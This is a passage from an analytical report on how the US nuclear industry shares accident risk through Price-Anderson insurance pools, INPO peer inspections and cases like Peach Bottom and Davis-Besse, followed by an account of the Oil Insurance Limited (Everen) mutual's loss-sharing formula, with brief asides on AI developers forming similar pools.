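Meanwhile the insurers advance some of the missing money and reclaim it from the defaulter. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the insurers must advance at most $30 million for one accident and $60 million for several. If a company with four reactors went bankrupt after a catastrophe, it could leave $664 million unpaid, and the insurers would cover less than a twentieth of that. The master policy's formula doesn't shift the missing share to the solvent owners, whereas NEIL can do this with its own assessments.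 The rest would therefore have to come from outside the pool.

### What the law supplies

Unlike a voluntary mutual, the Price-Anderson pool is compulsory. The text of the Act reproduced by OpenJurist requires the owner of a power reactor of 100,000 kilowatts or more to carry the most private insurance available on reasonable terms and to join the industry's assessment plan. An owner can cancel its certificate on 30 days' notice, but it must also notify the NRC and cannot lawfully keep running the reactor without equivalent protection. It still owes assessments for accidents that happened while it was a member. The safest owners therefore can't avoid the cost of insuring the rest unless they stop running reactors.

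The Act also channels claims to the reactor operator's cover. ANI's site policy insures anyone who may have helped cause the accident, apart from the federal government. That would include a company that supplied a faulty valve or, in Butler's example, the owner of an aeroplane that crashes into a reactor. American insurers exclude nuclear accidents from their other property and liability policies, so they avoid paying for one accident several times under policies held by the operator, its builders and its suppliers. They can therefore commit all the money they are willing to risk to the operator's policy.

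Channelling also helps victims, because they don't have to work out which company in the supply chain to sue. After a severe release, the operator and the others insured must give up most of their legal defences. Victims then have to prove that the release caused their harm, but not that anyone was careless. One federal district court handles the claims.

In exchange, the companies get a cap. Their liability for an accident ends at the total of the ANI policy and the assessments. Once payments pass 15 percent of the available funds, further spending needs a plan that the court has approved, so that early claimants can't use up money that later ones will need. (Cancers caused by radiation may take decades to appear.)

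Congress decides whether and how to compensate victims for damage above the cap. The Act commits Congress to considering further compensation and sets a procedure for preparing a plan, but it doesn't specify a source for the money. A future Congress could tax the industry, use general revenue or pay less than the victims lost. Victims would therefore be relying on a political promise, though a private mutual could not make such a promise.

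It is also unclear how the cap would work for a correlated loss. In 2011 three reactors at Fukushima in Japan released radioactive material at once, and damages to the public passed $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, because owners would owe a separate assessment for each reactor. But the specimen master policy defines a "common nuclear occurrence" that can combine releases from several reactors into one incident. If a court applied that definition, the cap might be closer to $16 billion.

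A plant with several reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts each counts as a single reactor for assessments if its total capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. The maximum assessment for six 120-megawatt units at one plant would therefore be $165.9 million, compared with $995.6 million for six large reactors.

Reactors below 100 megawatts are not part of the assessment pool. Under current rules, they need no more than $74 million of insurance, and the federal government covers damage above the required amount, up to a total of $560 million. Building many small reactors would bring back the federal guarantee that ended for large ones in 1982. These terms may change. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026) lists a proposed licensing rule for microreactors, planned for release on March 23, 2026, that would also affect the regulations implementing Price-Anderson.

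### A flat charge and a rated premium

Owners pay almost nothing for the assessment layer until there is an accident. In 2019 ANI charged them $30,000 per reactor to cover its administration and the risk of defaults. The fee was the same whatever the reactor's safety record, and so would be the assessment after an accident. The only reward these charges give an owner for running its plant carefully is avoiding its small share of the losses it prevents.

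ANI, by contrast, prices its own policies according to the type and size of the reactor, its containment, and the number of people and value of property nearby. It then compares the plant's radioactive releases, abnormal events and performance under NRC regulation with those of the other reactors it insures, and applies a credit or a charge. In *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), an interview published by the insurance broker WTW, ANI's Seth Breitmaier said that a site that fails to deal properly with natural hazards could receive a worse engineering rating factor and therefore a higher premium. A data centre next door can also raise the premium, because an accident could then damage more expensive property.

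ANI's own engineers inspect the sites. For the public liability policy, they examine programmes such as groundwater monitoring, fire protection, waste handling and emergency response. For a separate policy covering claims by contract workers, they look at radiation doses, contamination control and training. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*, these inspections are independent of those by the NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but the three organisations stay in touch to avoid duplicating work.

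Breitmaier gave ANI's engineers the aims of making claims less likely and ensuring that ANI can defend itself against those that arise. These aims often overlap. Good dose records help a plant protect its workers and help ANI contest claims about exposures from decades earlier. But better evidence can reduce an insurer's claims payments, as can safer plants, so a fall in payments would not prove that its inspections had prevented accidents.

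A bad rating from ANI would add little to an owner's costs in any case. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. If ANI raised it by a quarter because of a bad rating, the owner would pay an extra $275,000 a year. NEIL's outage policy for a Comanche Peak reactor pays up to $4.5 million for a single week of lost production. An owner that ignored the effect on its ANI premium would still have much larger reasons to avoid an accident.

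ANI also returns part of the premium when the industry has few losses. It puts about 75 percent of each premium into a reserve that can pay only claims and their expenses. Ten years later, it refunds some of that money according to the claims record of the whole industry. In 2018 ANI refunded $53 million, or 92 percent of the reserve premiums from 2008. On the same terms, the owner of a one-reactor site that paid $1.1 million in 2025 would have $825,000 set aside and get back about $760,000 in 2035. Owners recovered only 21.5 percent of the reserve premiums they paid in 1989.

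The refund gives owners a shared interest in avoiding claims, but it gives each owner only a weak incentive to be careful. A careless owner still gets a refund if the other plants avoid claims, and one expensive accident reduces the refund for every owner, including the careful ones.

The insurers behind ANI are free to leave, unlike the reactor owners. Several withdrew after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, and one left after Fukushima. Mergers and changes to the pool's business also reduced its membership, which fell from 58 companies in 1998 to 23 in 2019. But the remaining insurers took larger shares, and ANI's limit rose from $200 million to $300 million in 2003. The American Nuclear Society notes that the NRC announced the latest increase, from $450 million to $500 million, in October 2023.

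Some of this apparently outside money comes from the reactor owners themselves, through NEIL, the mutual they own. In 2019 ANI passed 27.1 percent of its liability risk to NEIL, so NEIL would have paid about $122 million of a full $450 million loss. ANI also reinsures some of NEIL's property cover, so after a bad accident each insurer would owe the other money when both most needed it.

### Payments after Three Mile Island

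The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 led to the largest payments so far under Price-Anderson. Insurance adjusters were ready to help by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. They advanced evacuated families cash for living expenses and asked them to return whatever they didn't use, and families sent back several thousand dollars.

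The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, then settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuits ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. The insurers paid about $71 million in total, of which about $42 million was compensation. The other $29 million, roughly 40% of the total, went on handling and fighting claims, even with the simplified legal system.

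Three Mile Island had $140 million of liability cover at the time of its accident. Claims used only about half of that, so reactor owners paid no assessment, and no accident since has required one. Between 1957 and 2018, ANI and its predecessors paid about $522 million in losses and expenses over 243 alleged incidents. Apart from Three Mile Island, most claims under the Act came from workers after single exposures, or from neighbours who blamed routine releases for illness or property damage. These cases are good evidence that the insurers can handle modest claims, but little evidence of whether the owners of 95 reactors would keep paying for seven years after a catastrophe.

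### The subsidy dispute

In 2024 Congress gave the NRC another 40 years, to the end of 2065, to bring new reactors under the Act. Existing reactors would have stayed covered for as long as they operated, even without the extension. In *Feds extend nuclear power subsidy*, the campaign group Environment America makes the main criticism of the Act, which is that it subsidizes nuclear power. The group argues that reactors would probably be uneconomic to build if their owners had to insure against the full cost of an accident, and that taxpayers would have to pay for everything above the liability cap.

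Supporters reply that victims might otherwise get less money, or wait longer for it. An ordinary lawsuit can bankrupt the company responsible, while Price-Anderson requires more than $16 billion of cover in advance, most of it promised by other reactor owners. Hanson (2021), then chairman of the NRC, told Congress that the Act benefits the public by settling claims promptly and fairly. The accompanying report recommended only modest changes and called the cost to the public negligible, although ANI, which profits from the arrangement, contributed much of the report's discussion of insurance.

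Both sides can be right, because the government can provide valuable protection for decades without spending any money. The value depends on the chance of a very large accident. An accident that caused $90 billion of damage would exceed the cap for a single incident by about $74 billion. Butler reports that experts in 1957 put the yearly odds of a serious accident at a large reactor anywhere from one in a billion to one in 100,000. At those odds, protection against the $74 billion excess would be worth between $74 and $740,000 per reactor each year. The lower figure is hard to believe after Fukushima, and the higher one is about two-thirds of the average ANI premium for a one-reactor site.

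The liability cap weakens the incentive to take care, but pooling weakens it long before damage reaches the cap. If an accident did $10 billion of damage, the company responsible would owe only $100 million per reactor in assessments, or 1 percent of the total. Once damage passed about $16 billion, a company whose only reactor caused the accident would owe nothing more.

An owner still has good reason to avoid a meltdown, since it stands to lose its reactor. The clean-up at Three Mile Island, most of it uninsured, cost nearly 14 times what the insurers paid in public claims and expenses. But the owner's own loss is the same whether the public loses $1 billion or $100 billion, so it gives the owner little incentive to pay for stronger containment or better evacuation plans, which could protect people nearby but may not save the reactor. The criticism is strongest for these measures, and the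 public has to rely on the NRC to require them.

The assessments give owners a reason to care about safety at each other's reactors. A company with ten reactors could owe $1.66 billion because of an accident at a competitor's plant. But the specimen master policy sets no safety standards, gives owners no right to inspect each other's reactors and doesn't penalise a poor safety record, so owners that wanted to check on each other needed a separate organisation.

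## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations: reactor owners inspecting each other

American reactor owners inspect each other's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation in Atlanta that they founded in December 1979 and still fund. INPO does not sell insurance. About every two years, it sends a team that includes staff from other reactor owners to spend two weeks at each plant and grade it. The owners' chief executives later hear every plant's grade in a private meeting. INPO is the nuclear industry's strongest evidence for peer monitoring, so it matters whether its success owes much to owners sharing the cost of accidents.

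### Why the owners founded it

Like Three Mile Island's owner, other reactor owners had weak safety practices before the accident. Joseph Rees, who drew on well over a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), described an appalling state of affairs across the industry. Officials told him that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". In October 1979 the presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict federal standards and told the industry to set and police its own as well. The owners created INPO two months later.

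Rees's explanation, summed up in the book's title, is that a bad accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so every owner's business depended on the least careful owner. INPO still uses this argument to recruit members. Its *Member Services* page describes an industry "where the reputation of one affects the reputation of many".

Peer monitoring in the nuclear industry probably did not grow out of a risk pool, which is a reason to doubt that a pool would produce it unaided. The blogger Devanney argues that owners acted because the Price-Anderson Act had made them each other's insurers. This is hard to believe, because in 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for someone else's accident, while the clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion. Owners had much more to fear from an order to close their plants. NEIL also did not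 exist until 1980.

### One evaluation

INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). It matches industry salaries, which a government inspectorate usually can't do. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gave the fullest outside account of INPO's work in 2011, when it considered whether oil companies should copy INPO.

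An evaluation team has about 20 members. A third are permanent inspectors, and another third are on loan for 18 to 24 months. The rest are working engineers and operators who join for a single inspection. The oil spill commission says they cannot come from the company being inspected, but INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes some evaluators from that company taking part. Companies lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. The visitors share what they know from their own plants and learn how another plant works.

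The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant and then two weeks on site, where it watches crews handle simulated emergencies and, if the timing allows, a real start-up or refuelling. It judges what it sees against performance objectives that INPO and the industry have written together, which are deliberately stricter than federal rules. The team describes its findings in a report rather than filling in a checklist. In 1985, for example, evaluators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania wrote that recurring problems with housekeeping, operator performance and leaks into the radioactive waste system showed a need for higher standards. They told managers to set those standards and hold workers to them.

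After another week or two of writing and review, INPO presents the findings to the owner's chief executive in person. The team can also share impressions that it could not prove in a report. INPO says these comments are often intuitive and are meant to catch a problem before it affects the plant's performance.

The chief executive also receives a grade for the plant's overall performance. INPO began writing summaries of overall performance in 1983 and later turned them into a number from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced). In 2011 about 40 percent of plants had a 1 and 40 to 50 percent had a 2. Most of the others had a 3 or 4, and no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. INPO has raised its standards as plants improved, so the proportions have stayed fairly constant and are a poor measure of progress.

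At INPO's annual conference for chief executives, its president takes the heads of the companies that run reactors (26 in 2011) into a private room and reads out the grade of every site. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. Others may offer to lend staff to help. At dinner that evening, in front of the whole conference, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. The oil spill commission quotes one chief executive as saying that the meeting gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

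The owner has to commit to specific repairs and changes, and the next team checks whether they worked. A plant with a low grade gets extra visits in between. If its owner still does not respond, INPO's president can go to the company's board and, as a last step, suspend the company's membership. INPO has never suspended a member, but it did persuade some companies in its first 15 years to shut plants or delay opening them, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, which reports the August 2010 testimony of James Ellis, then INPO's president, to the oil spill commission.

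### How the grades affect insurance

NEIL has used INPO's findings in its decisions since at least 1984. In a January 1988 letter, INPO's president, Zack Pate, recalled that NEIL had agreed to insure Philadelphia Electric, which ran Peach Bottom, on the condition that the company instruct INPO to send NEIL every evaluation report on its reactors. The company did so on November 13, 1984. Pate's letter is public because Austin (1988), then Philadelphia Electric's president, forwarded it to the NRC.

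By 2007 NEIL's representatives were reading the reports at INPO's office, looking for anything that might affect whether a plant was insurable. The oil spill commission found that they visited at least once a year to see the grades but took no copies. It also found that NEIL charged lower premiums to sites with top grades. Ellis testified that the grade counted toward a reactor's insurance costs. The grade is one consideration among several, since NEIL also sends its own inspectors.

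The commission called this a "tremendous financial incentive" to follow INPO's recommendations. It gave no figure for the discount, but the discount can't be worth very much. The South Texas plant paid $4.8 million for its primary NEIL policy in 2014, so even a quarter off would have saved it only $1.2 million a year. By comparison, INPO executive Jeff Place puts the cost of recovering from a very simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million, as reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

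Losing cover altogether is a much bigger threat. NEIL requires reactor owners to be active members of INPO. An owner that left INPO would have to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would get equivalent oversight, and the commission expected NEIL's board to start discussing whether to remove the owner's cover. No owner has tried to leave. Nearly all the onsite cover that the NRC requires comes from NEIL, so a company that left INPO might soon be unable to run its reactors lawfully. Membership is therefore hardly voluntary for an established reactor owner, although INPO describes it that way.

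### Peach Bottom

In December 1984, more than two years before Peach Bottom was shut down, INPO's evaluators found clear evidence of declining performance at the plant. They told the chief executive that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront or correct poor work. A year later, Pate wrote that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low", and INPO gave the plant a rating of 5.

Peach Bottom kept running for almost 15 months after INPO reported its grade of 5, although the oil spill commission says a 5 triggers a shutdown. Pate met the company's top two executives privately in April 1986, after operators made an error with a control rod. INPO also sent a small team to check on progress, and its next evaluation, that October, raised the grade to 4. In the meantime, the NRC criticised the company's management as defensive. Austin wrote that the company responded with two improvement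 programmes and reorganised its nuclear management at the end of 1986.

On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered both reactors shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. The commission's report credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order, but Pate credited six General Electric engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make its control-room staff more professional. The engineers went to the NRC after complaining to the company's managers and getting nowhere. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, adds that the NRC's investigators checked the information before the agency issued its order. INPO had warned of poor supervision for years, but the NRC closed the plant because of a tip from contractors working in the control room.

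The company then interviewed its staff and contractors. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

INPO had more influence once the company needed permission to restart. At the chief executive's request, it formed a five-person industry panel to advise on the recovery. The company mostly blamed its operators, but in August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that head office was at fault and that improvements at the plant would probably not last. INPO gave Peach Bottom a grade of 5 again in September. When its team presented further findings in October, the chief executive asked why INPO was raising all these problems just after the company had reorganised.

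Pate wrote to the board on January 11, 1988, calling the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and pointing out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while apparently nobody at head office had. He also asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. Austin sent the letter to the NRC on January 29 and resigned on February 3, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). Several other top executives also lost their jobs. In a letter that September, the NRC (1988) confirmed that its fine on the company was the largest it had ever imposed on a utility.

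The oil spill commission treats the episode as the moment when INPO earned its authority, and other owners do seem to have seen it that way. But Philadelphia Electric was able to answer INPO's warnings with half-measures until the NRC shut down its reactors.

### What happened to safety

In the early 1980s a typical American reactor produced 63 percent of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007, according to INPO, the median output was above 91 percent and most plants went a full year without an automatic shutdown. Radiation doses and accident rates among workers had fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels. Ellis gave the oil spill commission similar figures in 2010.

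These improvements are large and mostly easy to measure, but they are better evidence that the plants are well run than that a meltdown is unlikely. An automatic shutdown means something has gone wrong, but it is usually harmless. Meltdowns are so rare that their absence since 1979 proves less than it seems to. About 100 reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 4,500 years without one. At 95% confidence, that record rules out an average risk above about one in 1,500 per reactor per year. It is still consistent with a risk of one in 3,000, which would mean a meltdown somewhere in the country about every 30 years.

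INPO's contribution is also hard to separate from everything else that changed. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has always belonged to INPO, so there are no non-member American plants for comparison. Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, but those results depend on an assumption about what would have happened without INPO.

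Federal regulation is the most obvious rival explanation, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and can close a plant. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to the protest movements against new reactors, whose members learned enough engineering to identify each plant's faults.

Ownership also changed. INPO had 27 members in 2007 and now has 22, which suggests that fewer companies run larger fleets and can spread good practice internally. Some owners began selling electricity in competitive markets, where an idle reactor earns nothing, so they had a strong reason to raise output even without pressure from INPO.

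Age probably helped too, because operators learn a new plant's faults and fix them, and eventually replace some of the worst equipment. In the early 1980s, leaking steam generator tubes caused several events that INPO classed as significant. INPO started special visits to check steam generators in 1996, and by 2007 it was finding few serious problems, but it acknowledged that owners had also replaced many of the generators. Some reactors have also closed. If these were less reliable on average, the industry's figures would have improved without any change at the remaining plants.

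INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit for reliability, because it identified specific weaknesses, sent people to fix them and could embarrass the executives who ignored them. Nobody can say with much confidence how large that part is, and INPO's effect on the chance of a catastrophe is even harder to know.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had seeped through cracks and evaporated, leaving boric acid that ate into the metal, according to an NRC fact sheet. The lid is a vital barrier against a release of radioactive material. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called the discovery the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island. GAO found that the NRC had let the plant postpone a shutdown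 that was needed to check for cracks.

In this case, INPO failed to spot a dangerous plant. One of its main jobs is to spread lessons from one plant to the others, and boric acid had corroded two other reactors in 1987. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up earlier experience. The owner, FirstEnergy, admitted that its staff had not correctly applied industry information about the acid. The staff expected cracks to appear at other plants first because theirs was relatively new, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

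INPO keeps its grades secret, so outsiders can't look up the ones it gave Davis-Besse. But if the oil spill commission is right that no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s, INPO did not give Davis-Besse a 5 in the years before the discovery. The plant had lost much of its margin of safety, which is how INPO defines a 5.

INPO responded well afterwards. It published an analysis of the weak safety culture at Davis-Besse and told every plant to have its managers discuss the case, assess their own attitudes to safety and investigate any unusual condition they could not explain. Its evaluation teams later checked that plants had done this. In 2003 it began special visits to look for this kind of leak and corrosion, and in 2005 it added a new set of safety-culture principles to its evaluation criteria. INPO is evidently good at spreading a lesson once everyone has noticed the problem. But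 both INPO and the NRC missed the problem at Davis-Besse when the evidence was scattered and the plant's own staff did not believe it.

### The secrecy objection

INPO's members agree not to share evaluation reports with outsiders, and they avoid using them in lawsuits. When INPO shares a lesson from one plant with the rest, it removes the plant's name. People who live beside a reactor rated 4 therefore have no way to learn its rating. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether an organisation can impartially judge the industry that funds it.

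INPO responds that the regulator can see what it needs to. INPO encourages plants to show their evaluations to NRC staff on site, lets the NRC watch some of its work, and must make sure that any defect reportable under federal law reaches the agency. It also has an advisory council made up mainly of people from outside the industry. In slides for a talk at Stanford, Ellis listed confidentiality, tough language and numerical grades among the ways INPO holds its members to account. Presumably a shift supervisor will admit more to a visiting engineer, and the engineer will write more bluntly, if neither expects the evaluation to be made public.

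This is a fair point, but events at Peach Bottom count against it. INPO warned the company privately for three years, and head office reorganised but, in Pate's view, did not change its approach. The president resigned within a week of sending Pate's letter to the NRC. Publishing the grades without the reports might preserve most of the candour, but owners would then have more reason to dispute every grade.

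### What made it possible

INPO started with advantages that other industries would struggle to copy. In 1979 most reactor owners were regional monopolies whose customers could not switch suppliers, so a utility in Pennsylvania lost nothing by helping one in Georgia run its reactor better. Parts of the electricity market have since opened to competition, and INPO says its members still share safety information while keeping their costs and sales plans private. Monopoly may have mattered more for starting INPO than for keeping it going. Even now, a company can't take a rival's customers by learning how it maintains its pumps, whereas an engineer who inspected a competing AI developer might see much of what its customers pay for.

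Reactors also stand on fixed sites and use a small number of known designs, so an operator from one plant can quickly judge another plant. The oil spill commission thought drilling companies would find this harder because their technology varies more. Michael Bromwich, who then headed the federal offshore drilling regulator, warned the commission that companies might be reluctant to let competitors see confidential technology. Oil executives also wanted assurances that working together on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims.

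Good practice also paid for itself. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors. At Place's figure of $10 million per emergency shutdown, a reactor that avoided one every ten years would roughly cover its share. Owners could therefore gain from INPO even if there were no accidents to prevent. They would have less reason to support a peer inspector that asked for measures that protected only the neighbours.

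The NRC's backing may have mattered most. William Reilly, co-chair of the oil spill commission, wanted a similar body for drilling, but only if it was "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority" (Insurance Journal, *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, 2010). The commission's report gives two examples of what can happen without that backing. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It abandoned the programme as "fundamentally flawed" in 2008, after Bear Stearns and others had misjudged their risks. Federal regulators also let electric utilities manage toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

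Some of INPO's advantages are now weakening. Dozens of companies, many started by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme, only one had joined even INPO's supplier programme by April 2026, according to Camacho. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors. The smallest reactors also stay out of the Price-Anderson assessment pool, so their owners have one less reason to care about accidents elsewhere. In July TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as a member, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

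The NRC plans to inspect power plants less. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process is far more intrusive than anything the NRC does. INPO's inspections may well be that intrusive, but years of them, and the reorganisation of late 1986, did not stop operators at Peach Bottom from sleeping on shift.

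## Oil Insurance Limited (now Everen): sharing losses after they happen

Oil Insurance Limited (OIL), renamed Everen in 2022, is a Bermuda mutual that insures energy companies' property. If a member's refinery burns down, OIL pays the claim from its own funds, then collects the money over the next five years from all its members, including the refinery's owner. OIL's members therefore pay for past losses every year through their ordinary premiums, whereas NEIL has never used its power to bill reactor owners after a loss. OIL also seems to do very little inspection, so its history helps show whether companies that share losses start checking each other's safety on their own.

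### From 16 oil companies to 74 energy companies

By 1971 insurers had cut back oil companies' cover for property damage, pollution and runaway wells, according to HMRC's *Oil Taxation Manual*, a guide for British tax officials. Cover for catastrophes was the hardest to find and the most expensive. Sixteen companies responded by founding Oil Insurance Limited (OIL) in December that year.

The membership has since spread well beyond oil. Gallagher Specialty's *Energy, Power & Renewables H1 2026 Insurance Market Update* (2026) lists 74 members as of October 2025. They include Chevron, ConocoPhillips and TotalEnergies, as well as electricity companies such as France's EDF and the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power. Everen wants more members from outside the United States and from lower-risk businesses such as renewable energy, which should make its losses less volatile. ExxonMobil, Shell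 and BP are not on the list. Companies of that size can probably pay for a wrecked refinery themselves, and the richest AI developers might also decide that they can cover their own losses.

Everen pays up to $450 million to a member for one event and no more than $1.35 billion to all its members together. It had $3.918 billion of capital at the end of 2024, enough for eight full claims and part of a ninth. Everen (2025) says none of this capital comes from third parties. But OIL once owed outside investors $300 million, which it offered to buy back in 2006, according to Insurance Journal's *OIL to Buy Back $300 Million in Debt* (2006). In August 2022 Everen reported credit ratings of A from S&P and A2 from Moody's.

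OIL mostly sells first-party cover. Its policy pays for damaged property, whether the cause is a fire, an earthquake or a terrorist attack, and for bringing a blown-out well under control. The one important kind of third-party cover is for sudden pollution, which the member must discover within 40 days and report within 120. The policy excludes other claims by outsiders, and it excludes the income a company loses while its plant is shut. (An affiliate, Everen Specialty, has sold liability cover separately.)

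### Joining

The insurance broker Marsh described the rules in detail in *A Guide to Oil Insurance Limited (OIL) 2013* (2013), which it wrote with OIL's help. Some terms have changed since then, but Gallagher Specialty's 2026 description of Everen suggests that the basic design has not.

In 2013, an applicant to Oil Insurance Limited needed at least $1 billion of physical assets and stocks, at least half its assets or revenue from energy, and either an investment-grade credit rating or acceptable security. The asset and credit minimums still applied in 2022, according to Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine.

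Applicants had to report every loss above $5 million from the previous ten years and show a strong record on health, safety and the environment. OIL's managers could reject an applicant, restrict its cover or give it a higher retention than the usual $10 million. They discouraged applications from companies with only one site, presumably because a single accident could destroy everything the company owned.

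A member's limit could not exceed a tenth of its assets unless it paid extra. A company with $1 billion of assets could buy a limit of $100 million, or pay as though it had $3 billion of assets and get the full limit, which was then $300 million.

Each new member buys one share for $10,000 and signs the shareholders' agreement, which sets out the eligibility rules and commits the member to paying its portion of past losses if it leaves. A member's voting rights grow with the premiums it pays and the length of its membership. The board decides what OIL covers, but only a majority vote of the shareholders can change the premium formula. OIL may end a member's cover if the member stops paying, no longer meets the eligibility rules or becomes financially weak. A member whose credit rating falls too low must post security (usually a letter of credit), pay its premium annually instead of quarterly,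 or do both if OIL requires it.

A member whose share of any premium pool exceeds 30 percent must also post collateral against its future premiums. Few of the 74 members are likely to reach that level, but one or two AI developers easily could in a pool of four or five.

### How losses become premiums

OIL's Rating and Premium Plan sets every member's premium by formula, so individual companies can't negotiate. Each year a member declares its physical assets and inventory at the original cost in its audited accounts, before depreciation. It divides these assets among sectors such as refining, pipelines and offshore production. Marsh described eight sectors in 2013, and Everen now has sixteen.

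OIL multiplies the assets in each sector by a weighting that reflects how risky the sector is. In 2013, for example, it counted $3 billion of offshore assets as roughly $5 billion. It then adjusts the figure for the member's retention and limit, so a company that bears more of its own losses gets a lower figure. The result is the member's weighted assets, which determine its share of that year's losses:

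member's share = member's weighted assets ÷ all members' weighted assets

A member's share of a given year's losses does not change later. Once OIL has added up the losses for a year, each member pays its share in equal instalments over the next five years. A member's annual premium is therefore the sum of five instalments, one for each of the previous five years' losses, plus a charge for OIL's expenses. A company that sells a refinery will owe a smaller share of future losses, but the sale does not reduce what it owes for losses in years when it owned the refinery.

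A new member has no past losses to pay for, so this formula would give it almost free cover at first. OIL prevents this with a new-entrant premium. Suppose a company, Fir, joins with a 2 percent share in a year when OIL expects losses of $400 million. Under the 2013 rules, Fir pays $8 million in its first year. The new-entrant premium then falls by a fifth of that amount each year, to $6.4 million, $4.8 million and so on, while Fir starts to pay instalments on the actual losses since it joined. If losses match expectations, the two payments total $8 million each year.

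In total, Fir pays $24 million in new-entrant premiums, on top of its full share of the losses during its membership. OIL says members contribute no capital beyond the $10,000 share, but this $24 million works much like a capital contribution. Shareholders rewrote the method for new entrants in 2021, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Profits slide at OIL as mutual welcomes five new members* (2021), so a company joining today may pay a different amount.

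### A member with a fire, a member without one, and a member that leaves

Three invented members show how the formula works. Birch produces oil offshore and has $10 billion of assets with a weighting of 2. Cedar refines oil and has $20 billion of assets with a weighting of 1. Elm is an electric utility and has $40 billion of assets with a weighting of 0.5. Each therefore has $20 billion of weighted assets. If the whole membership has $1 trillion of weighted assets, each of the three has a 2 percent share.

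In year 1 Birch has a fire that costs $310 million. Birch pays the first $10 million and OIL pays the other $300 million. The three companies have no losses in year 2, but OIL pays $500 million to other members. Elm leaves OIL at the end of year 2. For simplicity, there are no other losses, and OIL has no running costs.

Each company's share of the fire loss is $6 million, paid at $1.2 million a year from year 2 to year 6. Its share of the year 2 losses is $10 million, paid at $2 million a year from year 3 to year 7.

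| Payment | Birch | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention on the fire | $10 million | None | None |
| Premium in year 2 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Withdrawal premium at the end of year 2 | None | None | $14.8 million |
| Premiums in years 3 to 6 | $3.2 million a year | $3.2 million a year | None |
| Premium in year 7 | $2 million | $2 million | None |
| Total | $26 million | $16 million | $16 million |

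Elm's withdrawal premium is the sum of the instalments it still owes, which are the last four on the fire ($4.8 million) and all five on the year 2 losses ($10 million).

The fire cost $310 million, but Birch pays only $16 million, which is its $10 million retention plus its $6 million share of the claim. Cedar also pays $6 million, though it had nothing to do with the fire. OIL's members want losses spread this thinly, but it means Birch bears about 5 percent of the cost of its own accident, so moral hazard is a serious concern.

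### How much members pay for their own accidents

Some of OIL's older rules made members bear much more of their own losses. HMRC describes one under which a member repaid part of its claims through higher premiums, usually over five years. In 2013 all members had to share 60 percent of each other's losses, and this arrangement was still one of several options each member could choose for the other 40 percent. Marsh calculated what each option would mean for a $310 million property loss.

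| Option in 2013 | OIL pays | Member repays individually | Member bears, apart from its share of pooled losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the other 40 percent too, for a higher premium | $300 million | Nothing | $10 million |
| Repay 40 percent of its own claims | $300 million | $120 million over five years | $130 million |
| Insure only 60 percent | $180 million | Nothing | $130 million |

A company that expected few accidents could save money by promising to repay 40 percent of its own claims instead of paying the higher premium. Marsh described the pool for that 40 percent as only slightly smaller than the main pool, so most members seem to have preferred to share nearly all their losses.

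In 2016 the shareholders voted to remove the "Legacy Retrospective Premium Plan" (Oil Insurance Limited, 2016), so the repayment option has probably gone. OIL now adds a surcharge, called an experience modifier, for members with unusually heavy losses. Under the version Everen adopted in 2025, the surcharge starts when claims paid to a member over five years exceed 150 percent of its premiums. It can add up to 50 percent to the member's premium each year, or 250 percent in total. The earlier version was based on three years of losses and could add up to 25 percent a year, or 75 percent in total.

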